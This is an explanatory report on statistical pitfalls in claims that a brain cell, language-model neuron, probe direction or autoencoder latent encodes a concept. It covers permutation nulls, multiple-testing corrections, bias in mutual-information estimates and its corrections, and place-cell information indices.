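# Statistical bias in claims that a unit or feature encodes a concept

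## What an encoding claim says, and how chance can produce one

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks often report that a small part of a system encodes a concept, for example that a cell in a rat's brain encodes a place or that a neuron in a language model encodes positive sentiment. Their evidence is usually that, across many inputs, the strength of the part's response varies with the concept.

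Any part's response also varies for reasons unrelated to the concept, and in a limited sample some of that variation correlates with the concept by chance. Researchers who search thousands of parts and report the best match will often find these chance correlations. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first and spent several decades working out corrections. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, now face the same problem with many more parts to search.

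In this report, a unit is anything whose activity researchers measure and interpret. A concept is the labelled property they say the unit encodes. Selectivity is how much more strongly the unit responds when the concept is present than when it is absent.

### Units in brains and in language models

The smallest unit usually studied in a brain is a single cell, and its response is a count of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that cells send one another. Electrodes pick up pulses from many cells at once, so software has to work out which cell produced each pulse. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, used electrodes to record from 139 mice. Their software returned 621,733 candidate units, of which 75,708 passed the checks for a well-isolated neuron. Brain scanners measure a much coarser unit, the voxel, which is a small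 cube of tissue containing a great many cells.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Interpretability researchers get three kinds of unit from these activations.

A model neuron is one number in such a list, at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this separate treatment makes each axis special, so a single neuron can carry a meaning of its own. In the residual stream, the running sum that all layers read from and add to, no axis is special and a concept may lie along any direction. Even where the axes are special, one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which is a large part of why researchers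 moved on to other units.

Researchers find a probe direction by training a small classifier, the probe, on labelled examples to predict the label from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction, and the unit's response to a text is the projection of the activations onto that direction.

A latent comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of latents, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so somebody has to name the latent afterwards, often from the texts that activate it most.

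These origins matter for the statistics. A model neuron is part of the model before anyone studies it. A probe direction tracks its concept partly because it was fitted to do so, so its accuracy on the fitting examples is very weak evidence of encoding. A latent is learned without the labels, but its name comes from a search through thousands or even millions of candidates.

### Measures of selectivity

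In the simplest case, a unit is either active or silent. A researcher has twenty texts, ten with positive sentiment and ten without. The unit has no connection with sentiment, and its state on each text is as random as a coin toss. In this sample, it happens to be active on six of the positive texts and four of the others.

| Measure | Definition | Value with no relation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
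| Difference in mean response | Average response with the concept minus average response without it | 0 | 0.2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Probability that a random response with the concept exceeds a random one without it, with ties counting half | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Enrichment over base rate | The concept's share of the inputs that activate the unit, divided by its share of all inputs | 1 | 1.2 |
| Held-out probe accuracy | Share of new inputs that a classifier labels correctly after training on other inputs | 50% here | 60% on these texts, 50% expected on new ones |
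| Mutual information | Bits that knowing the response removes from uncertainty about the concept | 0 | 0.029 |

Enrichment is common in work on latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), for instance, pairs each latent with the next token most over-represented among its activations, and accepts the pairing if the enrichment is above four. Mutual information has the longer history in neuroscience, though *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) also applies information theory to single neurons in artificial networks. Its formula is

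$$I(C;R)=\sum_{c,r}P(c,r)\,\log_2\frac{P(c,r)}{P(c)\,P(r)}$$

where $c$ runs over the values of the concept (present or absent) and $r$ over the possible responses. If concept and response are independent, $P(c,r)$ equals $P(c)P(r)$ everywhere, each logarithm is zero, and so is the sum.

### Bias in a finite sample

Every value in the last column is off, and the mutual information can err only upward. The 0.029 bits is a plug-in estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The estimate would also have been 0.029 if the unit had been active on four positive texts and six others. It is zero only when the counts in both groups are equal, and it is never negative. Errors from different samples therefore cannot cancel, and the average over many samples is above the true value.

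Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, call this gap limited-sampling bias and warn that it is often about as large as the information an experimenter hopes to measure, and that averaging over many similar neurons does not remove it. The difference in mean response does not have this bias, because it is too high as often as it is too low. It becomes biased when researchers drop its sign or keep only the largest values.

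### The null distribution and the p-value

Is six against four worth reporting? That depends on what an unrelated unit would produce. The null distribution is the set of values a statistic takes when the claimed relation is absent and everything else stays the same. A permutation test builds one out of the data. The researcher keeps the responses as they are, deals the labels out again at random, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is then

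$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null values at least as large as the observed one}}{B+1}$$

There are 184,756 ways to assign ten positive labels to twenty texts, and 60,626 of them give six or more of the active texts a positive label. So $p$ is about 0.33, and the result is weak evidence of encoding.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the added ones matter. Much genomics software left them out and could therefore return a p-value of exactly zero. A count over all possible arrangements can never give zero, because the real labelling is one of them, and a count over only some arrangements cannot justify a stronger claim. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, the faulty formula gives around 30 exact zeros even when no gene is associated with the labels, and those zeros remain significant after any later correction for multiple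 testing.

The formula also means that no p-value can fall below $1/(B+1)$. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, used it to compare probes on a trained language model with probes on copies of the model with random weights. They made 20 copies for each experiment, so their p-values could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. Shuffled labels are the right null for the claim that activations and concept are related at all. But an untrained network also passes on a good deal of information about its input, so the claim that training created the relation needs a null with random weights, like theirs.

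### Selection among many units

Now suppose the researcher searches 1,000 units, all unrelated to sentiment and each active on ten of the twenty texts. About 12 of them will be active on eight or more of the positive texts and on two or fewer of the others. Each will look like a sentiment detector with at least 80% accuracy, but on new texts their accuracy would be about 50%. This inflation is called selection bias. It arises when researchers choose the units that scored best and report the same scores they used to choose them, and it affects every measure in the table.

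Chance also produces hits when units are selected by p-value. An unrelated unit has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 0.05 level, so about 50 of 1,000 unrelated units will pass. This figure assumes a larger sample than twenty texts, because with so few texts the possible p-values are spaced far apart and fewer units pass. If 75,708 neurons, the number Meshulam and colleagues isolated, were all unrelated, nearly 3,800 would pass.

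The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This keeps the probability of one or more false hits at or below 5%, even when the units are correlated. However, weak but real associations fail the stricter threshold. In a permutation test, a unit can reach 0.00005 only with at least 19,999 shuffles.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims a procedure accepts. Often a few false claims do no harm as long as most of the accepted claims are true. To hold the rate at a level $q$, the researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is no greater than $(i/m)\,q$, and accepts every claim up to that rank.

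Benjamini and Hochberg tried this on a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart-attack treatments. Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.05/15, about 0.0033, and three comparisons pass. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for the comparison of deaths. It fails Bonferroni but passes under the new procedure, because it is below (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.0133. Their proof covers independent tests, but units in one brain or one network are seldom independent.

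*The Statistical Compass* (2026), a textbook, recommends controlling the false discovery rate for screening and using the stricter standard for confirmatory claims. If a screen with a 5% false discovery rate returns 400 genes, about 20 are likely to be false. That rate applies to the list as a whole, so it gives no guarantee about a single striking unit picked from such a list for a paper's first figure.

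### A null that assumes too much

Both corrections assume that each individual p-value is correct, which may not be true. Shuffling labels across individual observations assumes that the observations are independent, and recordings from a living brain rarely are.

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. A large fraction of the correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Firing rates and prices both drift slowly over a session, and two slow drifts will often rise or fall together for a while. A test that treats every moment as a separate observation then finds overwhelming evidence that the two are related.

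The same problem can arise in an ordinary decision task. Suppose a stimulus appears mostly on the left for a block of a hundred or so trials, then mostly on the right. If the electrode drifts and loses a neuron after the first block, the neuron will seem to fire for "left". The hundred trials in that block are closer to one observation than to a hundred, so a test that treats them as independent will badly underestimate how much the statistic can vary by chance. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* traces reports of a disputed class of neurons to the same error.

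To fix this, researchers can build a null that keeps the drift and removes only the claimed relation. If the experimenter set the blocks at random, The Transmitter recommends redrawing the whole sequence of blocks by the same random rule and recomputing the statistic each time. If nothing was randomised, as with an animal's spontaneous behaviour, researchers can pair the neurons from one session with the behaviour from another. In text, tokens from the same document share a topic and an author, so a null that shuffles single tokens will usually be too narrow, and shuffling whole documents is safer.

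### Estimating a value and testing for one

Correcting an estimate for bias can make it less useful for testing whether a result exceeds chance. For mutual information, Ince and colleagues explain that researchers need to correct the bias to compare values between experiments, but that the raw plug-in estimate is better for detecting whether a relation exists. The shuffled data used in the test have much the same bias as the real data, so the comparison is fair without a correction. Every correction also adds some noise, which makes a real relation harder to detect.

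A unit that beats a proper null after a search through 1,000 candidates may well be related to the concept, but its score is still likely to be too high. In a very large sample, even a trivial relation can pass the test. Suppose a unit is active on 51% of 100,000 texts with positive sentiment and on 49% of 100,000 others. The gap is about nine standard errors, far past any realistic Bonferroni threshold, but the unit carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about sentiment.

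### Whether the system uses the concept

Even if an association survives all of this, "encodes" usually means more than association. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) counts brain activity as representing something only if it serves to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature similarly requires its activation to be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates three easily confused claims about a latent, each of which needs a different test: that it predicts sentiment, that adding it to the activations steers sentiment, and that the model itself uses it to judge sentiment.

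Better statistics on the same recordings will not settle the matter. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a version of this for the scores researchers use to find latents, such as correlations, differences in class means and probe coefficients. Ordinary texts move a model's activations in only some directions. An intervention can push them in a direction that no observed text did, and two networks that agree on every observed text can respond to that push in opposite ways.

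One of their examples, chosen after the fact as an illustration, uses Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Zeroing the latent that scored highest for the task barely changed that probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, the sign of the change implied by a linear probe was correct for only 17–35% of such removals. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure its local sensitivity to each activation, were correct for 91–97%.

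So researchers intervene, usually by ablation, which removes a unit's contribution to see what changes in the output. Ablation can mislead too. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced brain regions tied to a decision without much effect on behaviour, which suggests that other regions take part. Méloux and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where redundant pathways can make up for the loss of a component that does matter. An ablation effect is also estimated from a finite sample, often for a unit picked out of thousands, so it needs a null as well, such as the effect of removing other latents that are active about as often.

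## Information in spike counts: how large the bias is and how it is removed

Neuroscientists have studied limited-sampling bias most closely in estimates of mutual information. In their experiments, the concept is usually a stimulus, such as an image or a whisker vibration, and the response is a spike count or a spike pattern. When data are plentiful, this bias has a simple formula.

### A neuron that carries no information

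Ince and colleagues simulate a neuron that fires between 0 and 9 spikes on every trial. All ten counts are equally likely for either of two stimuli, so the true information is zero. With 40 trials per stimulus, each count should occur four times per stimulus on average, but in any one experiment some counts might occur twice and others seven times. In the example they plot, high counts happened to occur more often with the first stimulus. The plug-in estimate is calculated as if these observed frequencies were the true probabilities, so a high count is wrongly treated as evidence for the first stimulus.

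Over 5,000 repetitions, the estimates centred well above zero. Their exact average is 0.090 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect neuron. Averaging such estimates over a hundred neurons would still give about 0.09 bits, but with a standard error of only about 0.004.

To see where the 0.09 bits come from, it helps to write mutual information as a difference between two entropies:

$$I = H(r) - H(r\,|\,s)$$

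The entropy $H(r)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ measures how unpredictable the response is, and $H(r\,|\,s)$ measures how unpredictable it remains, on average, once the stimulus is known. For this neuron both are $\log_2 10$, or 3.322 bits. The plug-in estimates of both are too low, and the estimate of $H(r\,|\,s)$ is further below the true value.

| Quantity, in bits | True value | Average plug-in estimate | Error | Error from the formula below |
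|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the response (80 trials) | 3.322 | 3.239 | −0.083 | −0.081 |
| Entropy given the stimulus (40 trials each) | 3.322 | 3.149 | −0.173 | −0.162 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.090 | +0.090 | +0.081 |

### Why plug-in entropy is too low

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the plug-in estimate from two tosses averages only half a bit. Half the time the tosses differ and the estimate is 1 bit, and the other half they match and the estimate is 0, as if the coin were perfectly predictable. The estimate is too low on average because chance makes a histogram less even than the distribution it was sampled from, and a less even histogram has lower entropy.

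Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, makes this precise with an identity. If $p_i$ is the true probability of response $i$ and $\hat p_i$ its observed frequency, then

$$\hat H = H + \sum_i (p_i-\hat p_i)\log_2 p_i - D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

The sum in the middle averages to zero because the observed frequencies equal the true ones on average. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed frequencies are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. So the plug-in entropy is too low on average unless only one response is possible.

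With plenty of data, the divergence is close to

$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_i\frac{(\hat p_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

The variance of $\hat p_i$ over $N$ trials is $p_i(1-p_i)/N$, so each term of the sum averages $(1-p_i)/N$. The terms for all $m$ possible responses add up to $(m-1)/N$, so the bias of the entropy is about $-(m-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits. This bias depends on the number of possible responses but not on their probabilities.

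The conditional entropy suffers more because each stimulus has only its own share of the trials. Suppose stimulus $s$ appears on $N_s$ trials and can produce $R_s$ different responses. The entropy estimated for that stimulus is too low by $(R_s-1)/(2N_s\ln 2)$. In the average over stimuli it gets the weight $N_s/N$, which cancels the $N_s$ and leaves $(R_s-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ for each stimulus. Subtracting one entropy from the other then gives

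$$\text{Bias}[I]=\frac{1}{2N\ln 2}\left\{\sum_s (R_s-1)-(R-1)\right\}$$

where $R$ is the number of responses possible across all stimuli. If every response can occur with every one of $S$ stimuli, this reduces to

$$\text{Bias}[I]=\frac{(S-1)(R-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

The simulated neuron has 2 stimuli, 10 responses and 80 trials, so the formula gives a bias of 9/(160 × 0.693), or about 0.08 bits. The terms the formula leaves out account for the remaining 0.01 bits.

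The formula also applies to the small sentiment example in the previous section, where the plug-in estimate was 0.029 bits. With two concept values, two responses and 20 texts, the expected bias is 0.036 bits, so the estimate for that unit was slightly lower than the average estimate for an unrelated unit.

### What the formula implies for experiments

Ince and colleagues stress that the size of the bias depends largely on the ratio of trials per stimulus to possible responses. This complicates a long-standing debate over whether the precise timing of spikes matters or only their number. A response window divided into eight slices, each with or without a spike, has 256 possible patterns but only nine possible counts. With two stimuli and 1,000 trials of each, the bias is about 0.09 bits for the patterns and 0.003 bits for the counts. An experimenter who compared the uncorrected estimates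 could wrongly conclude that timing carries extra information.

A correction that works well for entropy may also be too crude for information, because information is the difference between two entropies. In the table above, the entropies are off by 3% and 5%, which would be tolerable in many applications, but the information calculated from them is entirely error.

The bias can also be downward, though many authors have written as if it were always upward. Paninski points out that the formula gives a negative value when each response occurs with only a few of the stimuli. If every response could come from just one stimulus, the $R_s$ would add up to $R$, and the expression in braces would be $-(S-1)$. The bias is usually upward for weakly selective neurons, for which a false claim of encoding is also most likely.

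### The link to the chi-squared distribution

The reduced formula also follows from a standard test for whether two variables are related. Arrange the trials in a table with one row per stimulus and one column per response. Let $O$ be the observed count in a cell and $E$ the count expected from the row and column totals if stimulus and response were independent. Multiplying the plug-in estimate by $2N\ln 2$ gives

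$$2N\ln 2\;\hat I = 2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

This is the likelihood-ratio statistic for independence. When the observed counts are near the expected ones, it is approximately Pearson's chi-squared statistic, $\sum(O-E)^2/E$. If the variables are independent and the cells are well filled, both statistics follow a chi-squared distribution with $(S-1)(R-1)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the mean of $\hat I$ is $(S-1)(R-1)/(2N\ln 2)$. An unrelated neuron has zero true information, so the mean of its null distribution is its bias.

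The chi-squared distribution also gives the spread. With nine degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is 4.24, which corresponds to 0.038 bits for the simulated neuron, and 5% of values exceed 16.9, or 0.153 bits. A neuron that carries no information will therefore produce an estimate of 0.15 bits or more in about one experiment in twenty. The true rate is somewhat higher because an expected count of four per cell is low for the chi-squared approximation, which a permutation test does not need.

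### Subtracting the bias

One remedy is to compute the bias and subtract it. The psychologist George Miller proposed this in 1955, and *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), a paper on entropy estimators, credits him with the first corrected version of the plug-in estimate. Miller's correction adds $(m-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ to the entropy estimate. For the simulated neuron, subtracting the corresponding 0.081 bits from the estimated information leaves an average of 0.009 bits.

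Forty years later, Treves and Panzeri (1995) applied the idea to neural recordings in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*. They derived the bias as a series in powers of $1/N$, with Miller's term as the first. Panzeri and Treves (1996) explain in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* that the later terms are of little practical use, because they are either negligible next to the first or, when data are very scarce, grow so fast that the series becomes meaningless.

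A harder problem is that the formula requires the number of responses that *could* occur, but the data include only the ones that did. With ten equally likely responses and ten trials, about 6.5 different responses will occur on average. Using the observed count makes the correction much too small, while using the total number of response bins makes it too large whenever some stimuli cannot produce some responses, as when a stimulus silences the cell.

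Panzeri and Treves estimate the missing number from the data. For each stimulus, they try every value from the number of different responses seen up to the total number of bins. For each value, they estimate the response probabilities, giving the unseen responses a small share, and calculate how many different responses should appear in the recorded trials. They keep the value for which this expected number is closest to the number actually seen. Their assumption about the unseen responses is crude, but errors in it have little effect because it is used only in the correction.

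The test used simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins, where many stimuli produced few or no spikes. The raw estimate came within a few per cent of the true value only at 256 trials per stimulus. To reach the same accuracy, subtracting the information found in shuffled data, the usual remedy at the time, needed roughly 100 trials per stimulus, and the new correction needed about 16. The two simple ways of counting responses did little better than no correction.

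The number of bins, which the experimenter often chooses, also affects the information estimate. Without binning, every continuous response is unique and appears to identify its stimulus perfectly. Very coarse bins lose real information. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many bins as trials per stimulus, and running at least as many trials per stimulus as there are stimuli.

### Extrapolating from smaller samples

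Quadratic extrapolation avoids counting responses. It assumes that the plug-in estimate depends on the sample size as

$$\hat I(N)=I_{\text{true}}+\frac{a}{N}+\frac{b}{N^2}$$

and finds the unknown constants by making the data artificially scarcer. The researcher computes the estimate from all the trials, then from each half, then from each quarter, which takes seven calculations in all. If $\hat I_1$, $\hat I_{1/2}$ and $\hat I_{1/4}$ are the full estimate and the averages over halves and quarters, solving the three equations gives

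$$I_{\text{true}}\approx\frac{8\hat I_1-6\hat I_{1/2}+\hat I_{1/4}}{3}$$

For the simulated neuron, the three values average 0.090, 0.201 and 0.394 bits, and the extrapolated result is about −0.03 bits. That is closer to zero than the raw estimate but less accurate than simple subtraction, because each quarter of the data has only ten trials per stimulus for ten possible responses, too few for the assumed curve to hold.

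### A prior that is flat on entropy

Both methods need most responses to occur several times. *Entropy and inference, revisited* (Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, 2002) introduced a Bayesian method, now known as NSB, that does not need this. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible distribution is before any data arrive. The obvious prior, which treats all distributions as equally plausible, makes a strong assumption about entropy. With 1,000 possible responses, nearly all distributions have an entropy about 0.6 bits below the maximum, so the estimate is almost fixed before the experiment begins.

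The NSB prior is instead approximately flat on the entropy. Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues compare the two choices in *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, using a coin with an unknown chance of heads. With a prior that is flat on the chance of heads, entropy estimates from small samples are wrong by more than twice their error bars. With a prior that is flat on the entropy, the errors are roughly as large as the error bars or smaller, even after a single toss.

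They explain why sparse data can be enough by analogy with shared birthdays. In a group of about 23 people, there is a reasonable chance that two share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Someone who did not know the length of the year could therefore ask far fewer than 365 people and estimate it from how often their birthdays coincide. Repeated responses in a recording can be used in the same way, as long as there are clearly more than one or two repeats.

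Nemenman and colleagues applied the method to H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. A 30-millisecond response, cut into one-millisecond slices, has about a billion conceivable patterns, too many to sample in full. The team found nearly a third more information about the motion when they raised the time resolution from 2 to 0.2 milliseconds. Raw estimates would be almost useless for this comparison, because finer slices allow more patterns, which increases the bias. *Inference of Entropies of Discrete Random Variables with Unknown Cardinalities* shows that the method also has a sensible limit when the number of possible responses is unknown or infinite, so they don't have to be counted.

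The drawback of Bayesian estimators is that they depend on the prior. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021) warns that a prior can be "too good", meaning that the analyst chose it to suit structure that the sample is too small to reveal. The paper's own estimates of mutual information fall to zero as the sample shrinks, whereas those in earlier Bayesian work stayed steady or rose. It defends the zero on the grounds that such a small sample shows no regularities. That seems fair, because an estimate that holds steady on almost no data must get its value from something other than the data.

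### The shuffled estimator

The last correction in common use works for responses with several parts, such as the spikes of several neurons recorded together. Montemurro, Senatore and Panzeri (2007), in *Tight data-robust bounds to mutual information combining shuffling and model selection techniques*, cancel most of the bias by adding and subtracting two further entropies:

$$I_{\text{sh}} = H(r)-H_{\text{ind}}(r|s)+H_{\text{sh}}(r|s)-H(r|s)$$

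Both new terms estimate what the response entropy would be if the neurons varied independently for a given stimulus. The first, $H_{\text{ind}}$, is calculated by estimating each neuron's response probabilities separately and multiplying them. It has little bias because each neuron alone has few possible responses. The second, $H_{\text{sh}}$, is the estimated entropy of the combined patterns after each neuron's responses are shuffled among trials with the same stimulus. With unlimited data the two terms would be equal and cancel. In a finite sample, $H_{\text{sh}}$ is too low by nearly as much as $H(r|s)$, so their errors nearly cancel.

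Unlike a permutation test, this shuffling keeps each response with its stimulus, so it preserves the information and removes only the correlations between neurons. For a single spike count there is nothing to shuffle, so $I_{\text{sh}}$ equals the ordinary estimate.

Ince and colleagues compare the methods on eight simulated neurons. They set the firing probabilities to those of eight real cells in the part of a rat's brain that processes touch, between 10 and 15 milliseconds after each of 13 whisker vibrations. Each neuron either fired or did not, so there were 256 possible patterns. Without correction, the bias became negligible only at 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 for every possible pattern. All the corrections generally helped, and NSB was the most effective of those applied to the ordinary estimate. The shuffled estimator left much smaller errors, and the choice of correction used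 with it hardly mattered. Taking computing time into account, they prefer the shuffled estimator with the Panzeri–Treves correction, which was accurate from about 256 trials per stimulus.

This leads to the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least as many trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) reach the same figure in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* and recommend combining the shuffled estimator with one of the other corrections. The rule assumes that the neurons' variations are only weakly correlated, since the shuffled estimator works best in that case. The raw estimate needs far more data, 32 trials per response, so a study that reports raw values cannot use this rule to justify its number of trials.

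### When there are fewer trials than responses

Experimenters who collect more data often also use it to distinguish more responses, by choosing finer bins. Paninski proved that if the number of trials per response therefore never grows, longer recordings do not remove the bias. This holds for the plug-in estimate, for Miller's correction and for the jackknife, which corrects the estimate by recomputing it with each trial left out in turn.

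Suppose all responses are equally likely and the number of trials equals the number of possible responses. About 37% of the responses never occur and others occur two or three times, so the histogram looks uneven no matter how many possible responses there are. By Paninski's formulas, the plug-in entropy is 0.83 bits too low, and Miller's correction, using only the observed responses, leaves it 0.37 bits too low. With far fewer trials than possible responses, Miller's correction adds at most about 0.7 bits and the jackknife at most about 1.4, however large the bias is.

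The estimates also vary little from one experiment to the next in this regime, so an error bar based on their spread will be short and usually miss the true value. Paninski concluded that earlier studies with about one trial per response, or fewer, were probably biased even with a correction. He asked that authors always report the number of trials and bins.

No estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution, because the average of any estimator over all possible samples is a polynomial in the response probabilities, and entropy, which contains logarithms, is not. Paninski therefore designed an estimator to keep the worst-case error small. It counts how many responses occurred once, twice and so on, and weights each count to minimise an upper bound on the total error. For 50 samples and 200 possible responses, on a family of distributions whose errors he could calculate exactly,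 its largest error was about half that of the jackknife and a fifth that of the plug-in estimate.

Later estimators need less data, but they have not removed the data requirement. *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* derives estimators whose bias is exponentially small when each response occurs many times, and whose errors are smaller than those of most other estimators when responses occur less often. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) covers the case where one variable has few values and the other has many, such as two stimuli and thousands of spike patterns. Its estimator depends on the patterns that occurred at least twice. The patterns carry information about the stimulus if a repeated pattern nearly always occurs with the same stimulus, and probably don't if the stimuli that occur with it are as mixed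 as they are in the whole dataset.

In the worst case, even the best possible estimator needs only modestly fewer samples than the plug-in estimator. For two variables with $K$ values each, *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate information grows as $K^2$ for the plug-in estimator and as $K^2/\ln K$ for the best possible one, and $\ln K$ grows slowly. Paninski had also proved that no estimator is reliable for all distributions if the number of samples grows only as the square root of the number of responses. The birthday argument works with about that many samples, which is consistent with Paninski's result because birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year. Estimates from very sparse data can be accurate, but only for distributions of roughly the kind the method assumes.

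### Why the raw estimate can be the better test

As the previous section noted, a test for whether a neuron carries any information works better with the raw estimate. With fixed numbers of stimuli and responses, subtracting $(S-1)(R-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ lowers the real estimate and every shuffled one by the same amount, so their order and the p-value don't change.

Most other corrections depend on the data, so they vary from shuffle to shuffle. The Panzeri–Treves method estimates the number of possible responses, and that estimate can change with a single trial. Quadratic extrapolation multiplies the estimate from the full data by 8/3, including its chance fluctuations, and the estimates from halves and quarters of the data offset only part of that increase. The added noise weakens the test. A researcher can take the p-value from the raw estimate and report the corrected estimate as the number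 of bits.

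## Place cells: why rarely active cells look more selective

In the early 1970s, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in one area. Neuroscientists call them place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. The concept here is the animal's position. Many place cells fire rarely, which makes limited-sampling bias large. The bias also differs from cell to cell, so it can change which cells look most selective.

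### The Skaggs index

Most studies of place cells in rodents measure selectivity with an index that William Skaggs and colleagues introduced in 1993. The researcher divides the track into $N$ bins and computes

$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\quad\text{bits per spike}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time the animal spends in bin $i$, $r_i$ is the cell's firing rate there and $\bar r$ is its average rate. The index is zero if the cell fires at the same rate everywhere. If the animal spends equal time in every bin, the maximum is $\log_2 N$, which a cell reaches when all its spikes fall in one bin, as Climer and Dombeck (2021) note in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Deciphering the Neural Code with Functional Fluorescence Imaging*. For 20 bins, the maximum is 4.3 bits.

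Souza, Pavão and colleagues (2018), in *On Information Metrics for Spatial Coding*, derive the index from mutual information. They take time steps so short that the cell fires at most one spike in each, and keep only the terms proportional to the length of the step. This gives a rate in bits per second, and dividing it by the average firing rate gives bits per spike. The index needs only the average rate in each bin, which is easier to estimate than the full distribution of spike counts. But averaging hides differences between laps, so a cell that fires ten spikes on one lap and none on the next nine can score the same as one that fires one spike on every lap.

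### Why a few spikes look concentrated

Let $q_i$ be the share of the cell's spikes that fall in bin $i$. Since $q_i=p_ir_i/\bar r$, the index equals $\sum_i q_i\log_2(q_i/p_i)$. If the animal spends equal time in every bin, this is $\log_2 N$ minus the entropy of the spikes' positions. The plug-in estimate of that entropy is too low on average, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the index is too high. The sample size is the number of spikes, so even a long recording of a quiet cell gives a small sample.

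Suppose a cell fires five spikes on a track with 20 equally visited bins. Even if the spikes are spread as evenly as possible, each in a different bin, the index is 2 bits. A cell that fires evenly over one half of the track and never in the other half has a true index of only 1 bit. The five-spike cell will therefore look at least twice as selective, even if its firing is unrelated to position.

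The table gives the average index for an untuned cell and for a cell that fires evenly within a field of five bins and nowhere else.

| Spikes recorded | Untuned cell (true value 0) | Cell with a five-bin field (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.19 | 2.71 |
| 15 | 1.03 | 2.21 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2.03 |

Real recordings often fall in the upper rows. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, recorded from nine mice running back and forth on narrow tracks. They used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a cell is active and software estimates the spikes from the brightness. This method misses some spikes, so the data are sparser than those from electrodes. They counted 44,981 place cells over all sessions, counting a cell once for each session in which it qualified.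 On average, a cell was active in only about 27 time bins per 20-minute session, and each bin usually lasted 50 milliseconds.

The average index fell as the researchers included more minutes of data, although the cells' tuning did not change. In shuffled data, the average index stayed above zero. One untuned cell with few spikes scored higher than a cell with significant tuning and many spikes.

The bias can also hide real effects. The mice ran more laps as they got to know a track, so the early sessions had less data and a larger upward bias. In short samples, the uncorrected index showed no increase in spatial information with learning, but the corrected index did. The uncorrected index also showed no relation between a cell's peak firing rate and its information per spike. After correction, cells with higher peak rates carried clearly more information per spike.

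### Shifting the spikes or scattering them

To test whether a cell was tuned at all, Sheintuch and colleagues built a null distribution from 1,000 cyclic shifts. Each shift moved the whole spike train in time relative to the animal's path and wrapped the end around to the beginning. They counted a cell as tuned if its real index was higher than 95% of the shifted ones.

A simpler method scatters the spikes at random over the session, but this also breaks up bursts. Suppose an untuned cell fires 30 spikes in six bursts of five, and each burst falls within one of the 20 bins. The spikes then provide only six independent samples of position, so the cell's index averages about 2 bits. If the researcher scatters the 30 spikes separately, the shuffled index averages only 0.53 bits, and the cell looks strongly tuned. A cyclic shift keeps the bursts together, so the shuffled values are about as high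 as the real one.

As this predicts, Sheintuch and colleagues found significantly more place cells with random shuffles than with cyclic shifts. Cyclic shifts can still give false positives if the firing rate and the animal's behaviour both drift slowly over the session.

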